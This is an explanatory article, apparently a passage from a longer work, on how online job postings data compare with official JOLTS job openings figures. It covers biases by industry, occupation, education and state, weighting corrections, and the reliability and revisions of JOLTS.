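Builders and restaurants advertise a smaller share of their jobs online than hospitals and software firms do, so the mix of jobs in a postings dataset differs from the mix of openings in the economy. A national coverage ratio does not show this difference, because a dataset with 70 postings for every 100 openings could include 70 per cent of every kind of job, or all the office jobs and very little building work.

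Researchers look for such differences by comparing a group's share of postings with its share in official data. They can then weight the postings so that the two shares match. Both steps require official figures for the group, which JOLTS has for industries and states but not for occupations or levels of education.

### Industries

*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Hershbein and Kahn, 2018) studies how recessions change the skills employers ask for, and its appendix checks the paper's Burning Glass data against JOLTS. Two other comparisons cover different years.

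| Comparison with JOLTS | Period | Over-represented in postings | Under-represented in postings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnevale and colleagues | Second quarter of 2013 | Education, real estate, manufacturing | Government, construction |
| Hershbein and Kahn | 2007 and 2010–2015 | Health care, finance, education | Accommodation and food services, government, construction |
| Burning Glass | June 2017 to June 2018 | Health care | Construction |

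Construction is under-represented in all three studies. Manufacturing and real estate stand out in only one, perhaps because the company revised its industry codes between studies.

Hershbein and Kahn call most of the differences small, and Burning Glass reports that most industries are within 3 percentage points of their share in JOLTS. But a 3-point gap is large for a small industry. If construction had 4.5 per cent of openings and only 1.5 per cent of postings, it would still be within 3 points, even though two thirds of its expected postings would be missing.

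The comparisons probably also understate the bias, because they compare a flow of new postings with a stock of openings. The table uses the July 2026 JOLTS figures to show how much an industry's share depends on whether it is measured as a flow or a stock.

| Industry | Share of month-end openings | Share of the month's hires |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Accommodation and food services | 9.3% | 14.6% |
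| Professional and business services | 15.7% | 17.8% |
| Health care and social assistance | 19.8% | 13.4% |
| Finance and insurance | 3.9% | 1.8% |

If every employer advertised every job online exactly once, new postings would be distributed across industries roughly like hires. Compared with openings, construction would then look over-represented by almost 3 percentage points and health care under-represented by more than 6. The published comparisons show the opposite for both industries, so construction employers must advertise even less, relative to health care employers, than the gap between postings and openings suggests. Some of the difference may come from health care employers reposting jobs during long searches.

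### Occupations

There are no official figures on openings by occupation, so Burning Glass compared each occupation's share of its postings from June 2017 to June 2018 with the occupation's share of employment in the Occupational Employment Statistics (OES), a federal survey that counts filled jobs. The correlation was about 0.62, so differences in employment account for only about 38 per cent (0.62 squared) of the variation in posting shares between occupations.

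Management, computer and healthcare practitioner jobs made up a larger share of postings than of employment, while food preparation, office support, construction, production, personal care and education jobs made up a smaller share. Burning Glass's chart compares postings with employment, although the company writes that professional roles are over-represented "when compared to JOLTS data".

As benchmarks for 2007 and 2010–2015, Hershbein and Kahn used employment in OES and job starts in the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that interviews the same people in successive months. They counted a job start when, from one month to the next, someone moved into work, named a new employer or reported a new occupation.

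The share of online postings for computer and mathematical jobs was more than four times their share of either employment or job starts. In 2007, their share of postings was about 11 percentage points higher than their share of job starts, while construction's was about 7 points lower. Management, healthcare practitioner and business jobs were also over-represented, though less so.

Faster turnover in computer jobs cannot explain the fourfold difference, because it would have raised their share of job starts too. Online advertising cannot explain all of it either. In June 2013, Burning Glass's new postings equalled about 37 per cent of all new vacancies. If computer jobs' share of new vacancies was similar to their share of job starts, but their share of postings was four times as large, their postings would equal about 148 per cent of their vacancies. Even if employers advertised every computer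 job online, many of those jobs must have been posted more than once, or some postings must not have corresponded to an actual job.

A few states survey employers about vacancies by occupation, and these surveys are a better benchmark than employment. Hershbein and Kahn cite a 2014 comparison by Jonathan Rothwell that used them for selected metropolitan areas. Computer, management and business jobs were again over-represented in the Burning Glass data, while healthcare support, transport, maintenance, sales and food service jobs were under-represented. The direction of the bias therefore does not depend on using employment as the benchmark, although its size may.

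A more recent study used another source of postings, the National Labor Exchange, a job bank that state workforce agencies run jointly with an association of employers. According to the LMI Institute, the economist Marissa Hashizume compared about 11.5 million expired postings with about 183.8 million job changes estimated from the CPS for 2025. Most of the 22 major occupational groups had shares within two percentage points of each other. The three largest exceptions in the institute's summary were:

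| Occupational group | Share of job changes | Share of expired postings | Postings share ÷ job-change share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 6% | 2% | 0.3 |
| Computer and mathematical | 4% | 7% | 1.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5% | 14% | 2.8 |

Computer jobs are much less over-represented here than in the Burning Glass data that Hershbein and Kahn used. The two studies used different collections of postings, so this difference does not show that the bias has shrunk. The LMI Institute attributes much of the remaining excess to remote work, since an employer may advertise one software job in dozens of states. The Exchange has a method for removing these duplicates from national counts, but state counts can still include them.

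The CPS count of 183.8 million job changes is also surprisingly high. At the 2026 pace in JOLTS, employers make a little over 60 million hires a year, about a third as many. The CPS count may therefore include changes that employers wouldn't count as hires, such as a move to a new occupation with the same employer. If such changes are more common in some occupations than in others, part of the difference in shares comes from the benchmark.

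### Why employment is a poor benchmark for openings

Burning Glass defends using employment as a benchmark by arguing that a rise in employment "would intuitively be proportional to the increase in job postings". Employment would be a good benchmark only if every occupation had the same number of openings per filled job, but this ratio varies with how often workers leave, how long employers take to replace them and whether the occupation is growing.

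Suppose a town has 1,000 cashiers and 1,000 accountants. Each month 5 per cent of the cashiers and 1 per cent of the accountants leave, and employers replace them all. A cashier vacancy stays open for half a month on average, and an accountant vacancy for a month and a half.

| Measure | Cashiers | Accountants | Cashiers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Hires in a month | 50 | 10 | 83% |
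| Openings at the end of the month | 25 | 15 | 63% |

In a dataset of every opening on the last day of the month, 63 per cent of the openings would be for cashiers. Comparing this complete dataset with employment would wrongly suggest that it had too many cashiers, while comparing it with hires would wrongly suggest that it had too few.

Hershbein and Kahn also did not expect postings to match either employment or job starts, because occupations differ in turnover and in how often employers advertise. These two official benchmarks were closer to each other than to the postings, except in occupations with very high or very low turnover. The choice of benchmark hardly matters for computer jobs, but in retail or food service, where many workers leave each year, comparing postings with employment understates the shortage of postings.

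A fixed bias does less harm to research on trends than one that changes. Hershbein and Kahn therefore plotted each occupation's gap between postings and job starts in 2007 against its gap in each later year. Most gaps changed very little up to 2015. Those that did change mostly narrowed, and computer, management and engineering jobs became somewhat less over-represented. This supports comparisons over time within those years, but it does not cover the years since, in which Lightcast has added sources and replaced its occupation coding.

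### Education

Carnevale and colleagues estimated that online advertisements covered 80 to 90 per cent of openings requiring at least a bachelor's degree. The figure was 30 to 40 per cent for openings requiring some college or an associate's degree, and 40 to 60 per cent for those requiring a high school diploma. They describe these as back-of-the-envelope estimates and do not show the calculation.

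One can come close to two of the three ranges from their other figures. They compared the education that advertisements asked for in the second quarter of 2013 with the education of the workforce in March 2013. If a group's share of openings equals its share of the workforce, then

share of the group's openings online = overall share online × group's share of advertisements ÷ group's share of the workforce

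The table applies this formula with their overall range of 60 to 70 per cent.

| Education | Share of workforce | Share of advertisements | Calculated share online | Published share online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 35% | 48% | 82–96% | 80–90% |
| Some college or associate's degree | 30% | 18% | 36–42% | 30–40% |
| High school or less | 35% | 34% | 58–68% | 40–60% |

The published range for high school jobs is well below the calculated one. In a footnote, Carnevale and colleagues say they used both these ratios and their own judgement of turnover and job creation. A downward adjustment makes sense for jobs with high turnover, which have more openings than their share of employment suggests, but readers cannot check the size of the adjustment.

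Online coverage of the group with some college may also be better than it looks, because the workforce figures record the education people have, while the advertisements record the education employers ask for. A customer service representative with two years of college may hold a job that was advertised for high school graduates, and Carnevale and colleagues note that employers rarely write "some postsecondary education required". Combining the two groups without a bachelor's degree avoids much of this problem. Together they made up 65 per cent of the workforce and 52 per cent of the advertisements, so the formula implies that 48 to 56 per cent of their openings were online.

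Missing data make the comparison less certain. Half of the advertisements stated an education requirement, but using only those would have exaggerated demand for graduates. The researchers therefore filled in the rest, mostly from the education of people aged 25 to 44 who worked in the same occupation and state. Under their rule, if half of an occupation's advertisements lack a requirement, three quarters of the missing values come from the workforce and one quarter from the advertisements that state one. More than a third of the final values would then describe existing workers instead of advertised jobs. This makes the education levels of advertised jobs look closer to those of existing workers, so the true difference may be larger. The researchers also found that the excess of graduate jobs was even larger when they compared advertisements with new hires, using data from a Census Bureau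 source.

The absolute percentages have all the problems of the overall figure of 60 to 70 per cent. If the overall figure is instead 27 per cent, as the month-end calculation gave for June 2013, the percentages for the three groups are 37, 16 and 26. The ratios between the groups do not change, and are more useful than the percentages. Relative to the workforce, graduate jobs had about 2.3 times as many advertisements as jobs for people with some college.

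### States and regions

The postings match official data much better by region. Burning Glass reports a correlation of 98 per cent between its postings and OES employment by state for June 2017 to June 2018, and a difference of less than two percentage points in every state.

Most of that agreement comes from the size of the states. California has far more jobs than Wyoming, so it has far more postings. Two percentage points is also a wide margin, because the 50 states and the District of Columbia average just under 2 per cent of employment each, and most are below that average. A state with 1 per cent of employment could have half or twice as many postings as expected and still be well within the margin.

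Online postings can match the distribution of openings across states perfectly and still badly misrepresent the mix of jobs within each state. Suppose one state has 80 openings and another has 20, and in each state half are office jobs and half are construction jobs. If employers in both states advertise 90 per cent of the office jobs online and 10 per cent of the construction jobs, the first state has 36 office postings and 4 construction postings, and the second has 9 and 1. The states' shares of postings are then 80 and 20 per cent, the same as their shares of openings, because the bias is the same in both states and cancels out when they are compared. But construction jobs make up only 10 per cent of the postings in each state, compared with 50 per cent of the openings.

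JOLTS publishes job openings by state, so employment isn't needed as a substitute for them. *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2023) used these figures to check a sample of Burning Glass postings from 2010 to 2020.

*How well do online job postings match national sources* (Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues, 2024), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compared Lightcast data with officially reported vacancies in the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The match was considerably better across large regions than across industries or occupations, although it varied between countries. This result is more persuasive than the company's correlation because the benchmark was vacancies, not employment. It supports using postings to see where demand is located, but not to compare the mix of jobs between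 states with different amounts of housebuilding.

### How a weight works

If official data give each group's share of openings, a researcher can correct the mix of postings. The first step is to divide both sources into the same groups, called cells, such as industries. The weight for cell c is

w_c = J_c ÷ P_c

where J_c is the cell's share of JOLTS openings and P_c is its share of postings. Each posting then counts as w_c postings instead of one. Cells with too few postings get weights above 1, and cells with too many get weights below 1.

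The example below has only two industries. Employers have 2,000 openings and the dataset has 1,000 postings.

| | Services | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 |
| Share of openings (J) | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Postings | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of postings (P) | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Weight (J ÷ P) | 0.78 | 3.00 | |
| Weighted postings | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

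Suppose 60 per cent of the services postings and 30 per cent of the construction postings ask for a degree. Without weights, the share for all postings is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 30 = 57 per cent. With weights, it is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 51 per cent. The weights remove the part of the error caused by the dataset having too few construction jobs.

These weights change the mix of postings but keep their total at 1,000. Dividing each cell's openings by its postings gives weights that also estimate the number of openings. Each services posting then represents 1,400 ÷ 900 = 1.56 openings, and each construction posting represents 6.

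Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because a few postings stand for many jobs. Statisticians usually approximate the number of equally weighted postings that would give the same precision by dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. In the example this is 1,000² ÷ 1,444, or about 690, so weighting loses the equivalent of about 310 postings. That loss matters little in a dataset of millions, but it matters more for a rare skill, where a handful of heavily weighted postings can change the result.

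A weight may also correct for something other than offline recruitment. If P_c is a share of new postings, the weight for construction compares a flow (new postings) with a stock (job openings). Construction jobs fill quickly, which raises their share of new postings relative to their share of openings and lowers the weight. The weighted shares still match JOLTS, but the weight does not measure how much of the industry's hiring happens offline.

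### Weighting by occupation to match employment

In another OECD working paper, *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis*, Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021) compared postings from 2010 to 2019 with official employment by occupation in six countries, including the United States. They proposed occupation weights designed to make the data representative by occupation and country. They judged the unweighted data most useful for high-skill occupations and for recruitment that tends to happen online.

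The basic weight for matching postings to employment is an occupation's share of employment divided by its share of postings. In the data that Hershbein and Kahn used, computer jobs' share of postings was more than four times their share of employment, so their weight would be less than 0.25, a larger correction than any industry weight could make.

But weights of this kind make postings resemble the jobs people already have rather than the jobs employers are trying to fill. In the town with equal numbers of cashiers and accountants, 63 per cent of all openings are for cashiers. Weighting a complete list of these openings to match employment would multiply each cashier's job by 0.8 and each accountant's by 1.33, giving 50 per cent of each and making an accurate list inaccurate. Weighting would also remove some of the extra openings that a fast-growing occupation really has.

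Employment weights therefore suit questions about existing jobs, such as which skills a typical worker's job requires, provided that the advertisements describe those jobs well. Weights based on job starts by occupation would be better for questions about hiring, but they still cannot distinguish an occupation in which employers advertise more from one in which employers search longer or give up more often.

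### Weighting by industry in the United Kingdom

Turrell, Speigner and colleagues (2022), in *Transforming Naturally Occurring Text Data into Economic Statistics*, used official vacancies as the target instead. They wanted to estimate British vacancies by occupation and region, which the official Vacancy Survey does not provide, though it does publish figures by industry. Like JOLTS, the survey asks employers for their total number of vacancies. It samples about 6,000 firms a month and counts vacancies even if the job could not start within 30 days.

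The postings were about 15.2 million advertisements on the recruitment website Reed.co.uk between January 2008 and December 2016. Employers and agencies pay for each advertisement, which probably keeps the number of ghost jobs low.

They first converted the flow of advertisements into a stock. Each advertisement stays on the site for six weeks, so the stock on any day consists of the advertisements from the previous six weeks. From one month to the next,

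stock this month = stock last month + Σ (advertisements posted each day − advertisements posted 42 days before it)

where the sum runs over the days of the month. The resulting stock was about 40 per cent of the vacancies in the official survey.

Next, they matched Reed's industry categories to the official ones and calculated a weight for every industry i in every month m:

weight = official vacancies in i and m ÷ Reed vacancies in i and m

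If the survey showed 60,000 vacancies in an industry and Reed had 12,000, each Reed advertisement would count as five vacancies. The weights change every month, so they also correct for the gradual move of advertising to the web and for changes in advertising prices.

Reed's figures were close to the official figures in professional and scientific work, information and communication, and administration. The largest shortfalls were in public administration and manufacturing, which together accounted for about 9 per cent of vacancies in the official figures at the end of 2016.

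Turrell and colleagues gave each advertisement an occupation code and added up the weights by occupation and region. Their program assigned codes by comparing the title and description with the official text for each occupation. Its codes matched those assigned by hand for 76 per cent of 330 job titles. The statistics office's program could confidently code only about a third of a larger sample, and the two programs' codes matched for 91 per cent of that third.

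Weighting raised Reed's total from about 40 per cent of the official figure to about 100 per cent, and raised the correlation between the two over time from 0.93 to 0.98. The weights force each industry's total to equal the official one, so the higher correlation is not independent evidence that they work. It would have been exactly 1 without rounding and small differences in seasonal adjustment. The 0.93 is more informative because it comes from the unweighted data.

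No official figures existed for the results by occupation, which mattered most. Turrell and colleagues divided vacancies by the number of unemployed people in each occupation and found nurses and welfare professionals among the three occupations with the highest ratios, which fits the government's list of shortage occupations. The lowest ratios were for basic sales work, process operatives and basic farm work. They warn that these ratios may be low partly because firms seldom advertise such jobs online, which would mean the weighting did not remove all of the original bias.

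A second bias works in the opposite direction. An advertisement counts for six weeks even if the employer fills the job in two, which inflates the stock of vacancies that fill quickly. Many of these are for low-skilled jobs, which employers under-advertise. Industry weights reduce both biases where they vary by industry, but Turrell and colleagues do not know which bias is larger after weighting.

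### What weights leave uncorrected

A researcher could apply the same method in the United States with JOLTS. It would make the industry shares of postings match those of openings, but it would do little to correct the excess of computer jobs. Professional and business services had 15.7 per cent of openings in July 2026. If the industry had 18.7 per cent of postings, 3 points more and at the limit of Burning Glass's range, its weight would be 0.84. That weight would reduce the count of computer jobs in the industry by 16 per cent, but correcting a fourfold excess requires a cut of 75 per cent. Computer jobs also exist in banks, hospitals and government, where the weights might be above 1 and so increase the count.

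Researchers cannot make the weighting cells much finer, because JOLTS does not publish figures for each industry within each state. They can still use both sets of totals through raking, which adjusts the postings to match the industry totals, then the state totals, and repeats the two steps until both fit. Raking keeps the relationship between industry and state already in the postings, apart from the adjustments needed to match the totals, so it does not supply the missing figures for combinations such as construction in Texas.

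Some postings will also be counted in the wrong industry, because Lightcast assigns industries by company and JOLTS by establishment. The weight for an industry is then applied to a count that includes jobs from other industries. Hershbein and Kahn found that 39 per cent of advertisements in their data named no employer, which makes it harder to assign them an industry.

The most serious limitation of weighting is that advertised and unadvertised jobs within a cell can differ. In the two-industry example, 100 of the 600 construction openings have a posting. Suppose these are mostly for site managers and engineers, and 30 per cent require a degree, while only 2 per cent of the other 500 do. In services, 60 per cent of openings require a degree, whether or not they are advertised. The true share for all 2,000 openings is then 44 per cent. The unweighted postings gave 57 per cent and the weighted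 ones 51 per cent, so weighting removed less than half of the error. The rest remained because weighting counted each construction posting three times to make up for the missing jobs, which were for labourers.

In general, when each opening has at most one posting and none is a ghost job, the error that remains is

Σ J_c × (1 − k_c) × (a_c − u_c)

Here k_c is the share of the cell's openings that employers advertise, a_c is the percentage of advertised jobs with the characteristic of interest, and u_c is the percentage of unadvertised jobs with it. For construction, the error is 0.3 × 0.83 × 28, or 7 percentage points. The error is zero if employers advertise every job or if a_c and u_c are equal. JOLTS data cannot be used to check whether they are equal.

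Weighting can make an estimate worse. Suppose 40 per cent of advertised services jobs require a degree, but 50 per cent of all services openings do, because employers fill many senior posts through private approaches. In construction, the figure is 10 per cent for both advertised jobs and all openings. With the same industry shares as before, 38 per cent of all openings require a degree. The unweighted postings give 37 per cent, because the excess of services postings nearly offsets the missing senior posts. Weighting corrects the industry shares but doesn't restore the missing senior posts, so the estimate falls to 31 per cent.

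The best available safeguard is to compare the postings with a survey that measures the same characteristic. Hazell and Taska needed this check because they could use very few of their postings. Only 18 per cent gave any wage information. After they dropped postings with wage ranges, postings without a job title or an identifiable workplace, and jobs that appeared in only one quarter, about 1.2 per cent of the original number remained. They multiplied this by the 70 per cent coverage from Carnevale and colleagues to estimate that their sample represents about 0.8 per cent of US vacancies.

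They describe the sample as broadly representative in its observable characteristics, though that alone does not rule out differences within an occupation or a state. They also compared its average wages with those of new hires in the CPS and found that the two were correlated by state, industry and occupation. This is direct evidence about wages, the quantity they wanted to study. No national survey records the skills that employers require for their unfilled jobs, so researchers who count skills in postings cannot make the same check.

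## Whether postings and JOLTS rise and fall together

A postings dataset that misses many jobs can still show how demand changes, provided it misses about the same share each month. If there are always 40 postings for every 100 openings, a 10 per cent rise in openings produces a 10 per cent rise in postings. For small changes,

growth in postings ≈ growth in openings + growth in the coverage ratio

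so anything that moves the coverage ratio looks like a change in demand.

### What the correlations show

In their 2014 audit, Carnevale and colleagues found correlations of about 0.75 between postings and JOLTS openings. In its later brief, Burning Glass reported a correlation of 85 per cent between the two series and 87 per cent between their trend lines over "the past 7 years", probably mid-2011 to mid-2018.

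A straight line correlates more closely with JOLTS openings than postings do. In the monthly figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in August 2026, the correlation between openings and a line that rises by the same amount every month from July 2011 to June 2018 is 0.97. The line contains no information about the labour market. Openings doubled over those seven years, from 3.6 million to 7.2 million, so anything that grew steadily in that period would correlate highly with them.

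In the hypothetical example below, openings and postings both grow by about 10 a month, but each grows more when the other grows less.

| Month | Openings | Change | Postings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 2 | 111 | +11 | 109 | +9 |
| 3 | 119 | +8 | 121 | +12 |
| 4 | 131 | +12 | 129 | +8 |
| 5 | 139 | +8 | 141 | +12 |
| 6 | 151 | +12 | 149 | +8 |

Online postings and JOLTS have a correlation of 0.99 in levels but −1 in monthly changes. Comparing changes removes the shared trend and tests whether both sources show demand speeding up or slowing down at the same time.

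Monthly changes in JOLTS are noisy, however. Published openings rose by 808,000 in July 2015 and fell by 589,000 in August, but actual openings probably did not swing that much. If half the variance in the monthly changes were sampling error, even a perfect measure of those changes would have a correlation of only about 0.71 (√0.5) with the published ones. It is better to compare changes over a year, because real changes build up over 12 months and sampling error mostly does not.

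Recessions also provide a better test than a long expansion, because both series have to change direction. *Survey vs Scraped Data* (de Pedraza, Visintin and colleagues, 2019) compared Dutch web vacancies with the official survey from 2007 to 2014 and concluded that both reflected the same underlying number of new vacancies. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, charted the site's postings against official vacancies in six countries, including the United States. Both sources fell sharply at the start of the pandemic and rebounded strongly when economies reopened. US openings in JOLTS fell by 34 per cent between February and April 2020, so this comparison shows that postings reflect a very large shock, but not how closely the two sources agree on smaller movements.

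### When employers change how they advertise

Employers moved much of their advertising online over the period these comparisons cover. Dalton, Kahn and Mueller found that Burning Glass postings rose from 22 per cent of new openings in 2007 to 49 per cent in 2020. At that pace, postings would have grown by about 6 per cent a year, or more than 50 per cent over seven years, even if the number of new openings had not changed.

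In 2010, the economist Regis Barnichon proposed a way to correct HWOL for the spread of online advertising, and the corrected series is called the composite Help-Wanted Index. *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data* (Cajner and Ratner, 2016) compared this index with JOLTS and found that the two agreed well until about 2012. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015, JOLTS openings rose by 48 per cent, while HWOL rose by 9 per cent and the composite index by only 4 per cent, so the correction made the disagreement slightly worse.

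Cajner and Ratner, writing for the Federal Reserve Board, traced part of the gap to Craigslist, one of five job boards that together carried about 60 per cent of online vacancies. Its competitors typically charged $250 to $500 for a one- or two-month advertisement. Craigslist had let employers advertise free in most cities, but it gradually introduced a $25 fee in groups of cities, including Detroit and Las Vegas in 2012, Baltimore and Pittsburgh in 2013, and Indianapolis and Milwaukee in 2014.

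The staggered timing made it possible to compare cities where the price rose with cities where it did not. The researchers used HWOL data for 52 metropolitan areas and estimated

log(advertisements in city i, month t) = α + αᵢ + αₜ + Σ βⱼ × price in city i, j months earlier + error

αᵢ absorbs permanent differences between cities, and αₜ absorbs anything that affects every city in the same month, such as a national recovery. The sum covers the current month and the four before it, because employers took time to react. If an employer moved from Craigslist to another board, its advertisements would usually still be in HWOL, so the estimate mainly reflects advertisements that disappeared altogether.

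They then used the model to estimate how many advertisements HWOL would have contained if prices had stayed at their level at the end of 2011. By the end of 2015, the price rises had lowered total advertisements by 12 per cent and new ones by 22 per cent. Without the rises, the composite index would have grown by about 15 per cent instead of 4, closing about a quarter of its gap with JOLTS. One website's prices can therefore noticeably change a national series.

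Craigslist's price rises also lowered HWOL's new-to-active ratio, because new advertisements fell by more than the total. A ratio of 0.60 would have become 0.53 (0.60 × 0.78 ÷ 0.88). If Burning Glass used an up-to-date HWOL ratio for its 2016 coverage estimate, the price rises could have raised that estimate from about 75 per cent to 85 per cent without any change in the company's postings.

HWOL and JOLTS continued to diverge in 2016. Sotherland and Hershbein (2016), in *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist*, noted that HWOL had fallen by 15 per cent since November 2015, although employers were still adding jobs. JOLTS openings fell by only 2 per cent between November 2015 and October 2016. HWOL had 119 advertisements for every 100 JOLTS openings in February 2014, but 79 in November 2016. The Conference Board's *Online Labor Demand Decreased 115,300 in November*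 (2016) put the HWOL total for that month at 4.72 million.

Other postings data also differed from HWOL. LinkUp collects advertisements from employers' own websites, and Dayton (2016), in *LinkUp Data Versus Conference Board's HWOL Data Series*, wrote that LinkUp had a "starkly contrasting" picture of demand that year. LinkUp sells a competing product, so its claim to be more accurate needs some caution, but changes in job boards' prices do not affect its method. In February 2017 Barnichon replaced the online advertisements in the composite index with JOLTS openings for the whole period after the first quarter of 2001.

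### An index fitted to JOLTS

The Conference Board changed HWOL's index too. Until 2020 it based the index only on online advertisements. The Conference Board (2024) describes the index since January 2020 as an estimate of the change in JOLTS openings, which it produces with econometric models that combine advertisements with other indicators, such as employment and total hours worked. In its simplest form, a model of this kind would be

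change in openings = a + b × change in advertisements + c × change in employment + d × change in hours

where a, b, c and d take the values that bring the predictions closest to the published JOLTS figures.

The modelled index is probably a better early guide to JOLTS than the raw count of advertisements. But its agreement with JOLTS is no longer independent evidence that advertisements follow openings, because the model is built to match JOLTS. If advertisements stopped carrying useful information, their coefficient, b, would shrink towards zero, and the index could still follow JOLTS through employment and hours. A fairer test would be to drop advertisements from the model and see whether its predictions for later months got worse.

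Nor can the index settle a disagreement between Lightcast and JOLTS, since it uses data from both.

### Revelio and Indeed in 2025 and 2026

Revelio Labs, which analyses online professional profiles and job advertisements, publishes monthly labour statistics to complement the government's. Its *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) reports that the company's active postings and JOLTS openings had both fallen by roughly 30 per cent since January 2022. The bureau's current figures show a larger fall in JOLTS openings, of 36 per cent by June 2025. If Revelio's postings fell by exactly 30 per cent, postings per opening rose by about 9 per cent.

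Revelio also counts many more postings than JOLTS counts openings. Revelio attributes this partly to counting every posting active during the month and including jobs that employers don't intend to fill within 30 days. These differences affect the level of postings much more than the trend, unless employers change how long they leave advertisements up.

Revelio's postings fell gradually over the first months of 2025, while JOLTS openings moved up and down. By December JOLTS openings were 12 per cent lower than in January, so Revelio's postings may have shown the decline earlier. Revelio could test this by correlating monthly changes in the two series, as it does for employment, but for openings it compares only levels and trends. For employment, it gives the correlation with the official payroll survey as 0.74 in one passage and 0.80 in another.

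Indeed's postings and JOLTS seemed to diverge at the end of 2025. Axios' *The jobs market is starting to show hard-to-ignore cracks* (2026) reported that openings fell by 386,000 in the first JOLTS figures for December, which put the openings rate at 3.9 per cent, down from 4.6 per cent in September. KPMG's *Fewer job openings but low layoffs* (2026) noted that Indeed's postings had levelled out.

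The bureau then revised JOLTS. In the current figures, the rate fell from about 4.3 per cent in September to 4.0 per cent in December. That is less than half the fall first reported, and it is closer to what Indeed showed at the time.

Postings and JOLTS openings diverged more in April 2026. ZipRecruiter's *April Job Openings Surge to Near Two-Year High, But Hiring Pulls Back* (2026) reported that JOLTS openings had risen by 731,000 in one month, or 11 per cent, while hires fell by 419,000. This took openings from 2 per cent below their average for January and February 2020 to 8 per cent above it. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026) reported that Indeed's postings rose by 0.3 per cent over the same month, to 2.4 per cent above their pre-pandemic level.

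Most of the additional openings were at establishments with fewer than ten employees. Postings on Indeed may have missed a real increase because such employers advertise less online. Alternatively, a few small establishments with large weights may have pushed the JOLTS estimate up. Openings were still at 7.59 million in May, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. JOLTS* (2026), and didn't fall back to about 7.2 million until June. Sampling error could still explain an increase that lasted this long, because most establishments stay in the sample for three years and an unusual one can affect several months in a row.

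The two sources agreed better about the direction of change over the year. JOLTS openings were 7 per cent lower in January 2026 than a year earlier. In September they were 5 per cent higher, and *US job postings jumped sharply in September* (Rugaber, 2026) reported a total of 7.5 million. About a tenth of US metropolitan areas had more postings than a year earlier at the start of 2026, and nearly half did by late September, according to *美国职位发布数量回升 劳动力市场重现活跃迹象* (东方财富网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by Indeed and Glassdoor. More than half of the areas therefore still had no growth in postings, although the national JOLTS count had risen.

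### How reliable the JOLTS figures are

Employers can refuse to take part in JOLTS, and more of them now do. Revelio puts the recent response rate at around 35 per cent, after a steep fall following the pandemic. According to the bureau's article on the survey, the number of establishments that reported openings each month fell from 8,731 in June 2021 to 7,071 in March 2022, or from 42 to 34 per cent of a sample of about 21,000. The official response rate will differ a little, because it leaves out establishments known to be ineligible.

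At a response rate of 35 per cent, each respondent represents nearly three sampled employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes on its response-rate page that a low response rate does not by itself bias the results. If the employers who answer resemble those who don't, the estimates are only less precise. In March 2026 the bureau began publishing separate response rates for each industry, region and size class (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *JOLTS response rates have been added to the online public database*, 2026), so researchers can now see which groups have stopped answering.

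Sampling error alone can hide quite large movements in JOLTS. Job openings rose from about 6.6 million in December 2025 to 6.9 million in January 2026, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) described them as "little changed", its usual wording for a change that sampling error could explain.

Revisions to JOLTS add to the uncertainty. The bureau collects data for its first estimate in 11 to 17 business days and for its second in about 45 days. The table shows the effect of the latest annual revision on the 2025 average, taken from KPMG's *Job openings rise, layoffs fall* (2026), alongside the figures for single months.

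| Period | Earlier figure (millions) | Later figure (millions) | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 3.87 | 4.15 | +7% |
| Average for 2025 | 7.3 | 7.1 | −3% |
| November 2025 | 7.1 | 6.85 | −4% |
| April 2026 | 7.62 | 7.59 | −0.4% |
| June 2026 | 7.36 | 7.18 | −2% |

The revision to the June 2013 JOLTS figure lowers the best-known coverage estimate from roughly 70 per cent to 64 per cent, which is the same 2.67 million active postings divided by 4.15 million openings.

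However, revisions have barely changed the JOLTS growth that Cajner and Ratner compared with HWOL. Openings rose by 47 per cent between December 2012 and December 2015 in the current figures, against 48 per cent in theirs. The Craigslist price rises also show a specific fault in HWOL, so HWOL probably misstated demand in those years. The disagreements of 2025 and 2026 are smaller and shorter, and JOLTS was partly wrong in at least one of them.

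### Whether JOLTS overcounted openings in 2022

JOLTS openings reached a record 12.3 million in March 2022, 77 per cent more than in February 2020. Some economists doubted that demand had risen that much. Jeff Horwich and Simon Mongey of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis suggested that a business might advertise one remote job in several places and so report it more than once. Preston Mui of the research group Employ America questioned the measure on other grounds. Some also speculated that technology had made it easier for firms to post jobs and recruit.

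The Bureau of Labor Statistics replied in August 2026 with *Debunking common misconceptions about the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, by Larry Akinyooye, Mark Crankshaw and Sean McIllece. They pointed out that JOLTS does not draw on job boards, then tested whether companies with several locations had reported the same openings at more than one of them.

The first test used individual reports from June 2021 to May 2022. The researchers looked for reports from the same company, month and contact person that gave the same number of openings. They found 112 such sets, covering 277 reports, excluding matches where the number was zero. After comparing the other answers and the interviewers' notes, they judged 22 sets to be likely overcounts. All 277 reports together represented only 0.31 per cent of weighted employment. Their openings rate was 6.06 per cent, below the overall rate of 6.82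 per cent, and the overall rate was the same to two decimal places without them.

The test only catches companies that report the same total for more than one site. Suppose a chain has three local openings at one shop and one at another, and its personnel manager adds the same five remote jobs to both reports. The totals are eight and six, so the test does not detect that five jobs were counted twice. The researchers acknowledge that it also misses companies with only one site in the sample.

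The second test covers both cases. A business with a single site cannot report an opening at two sites, so if double reporting had caused the rise, the openings rate should have risen more sharply at businesses with several sites.

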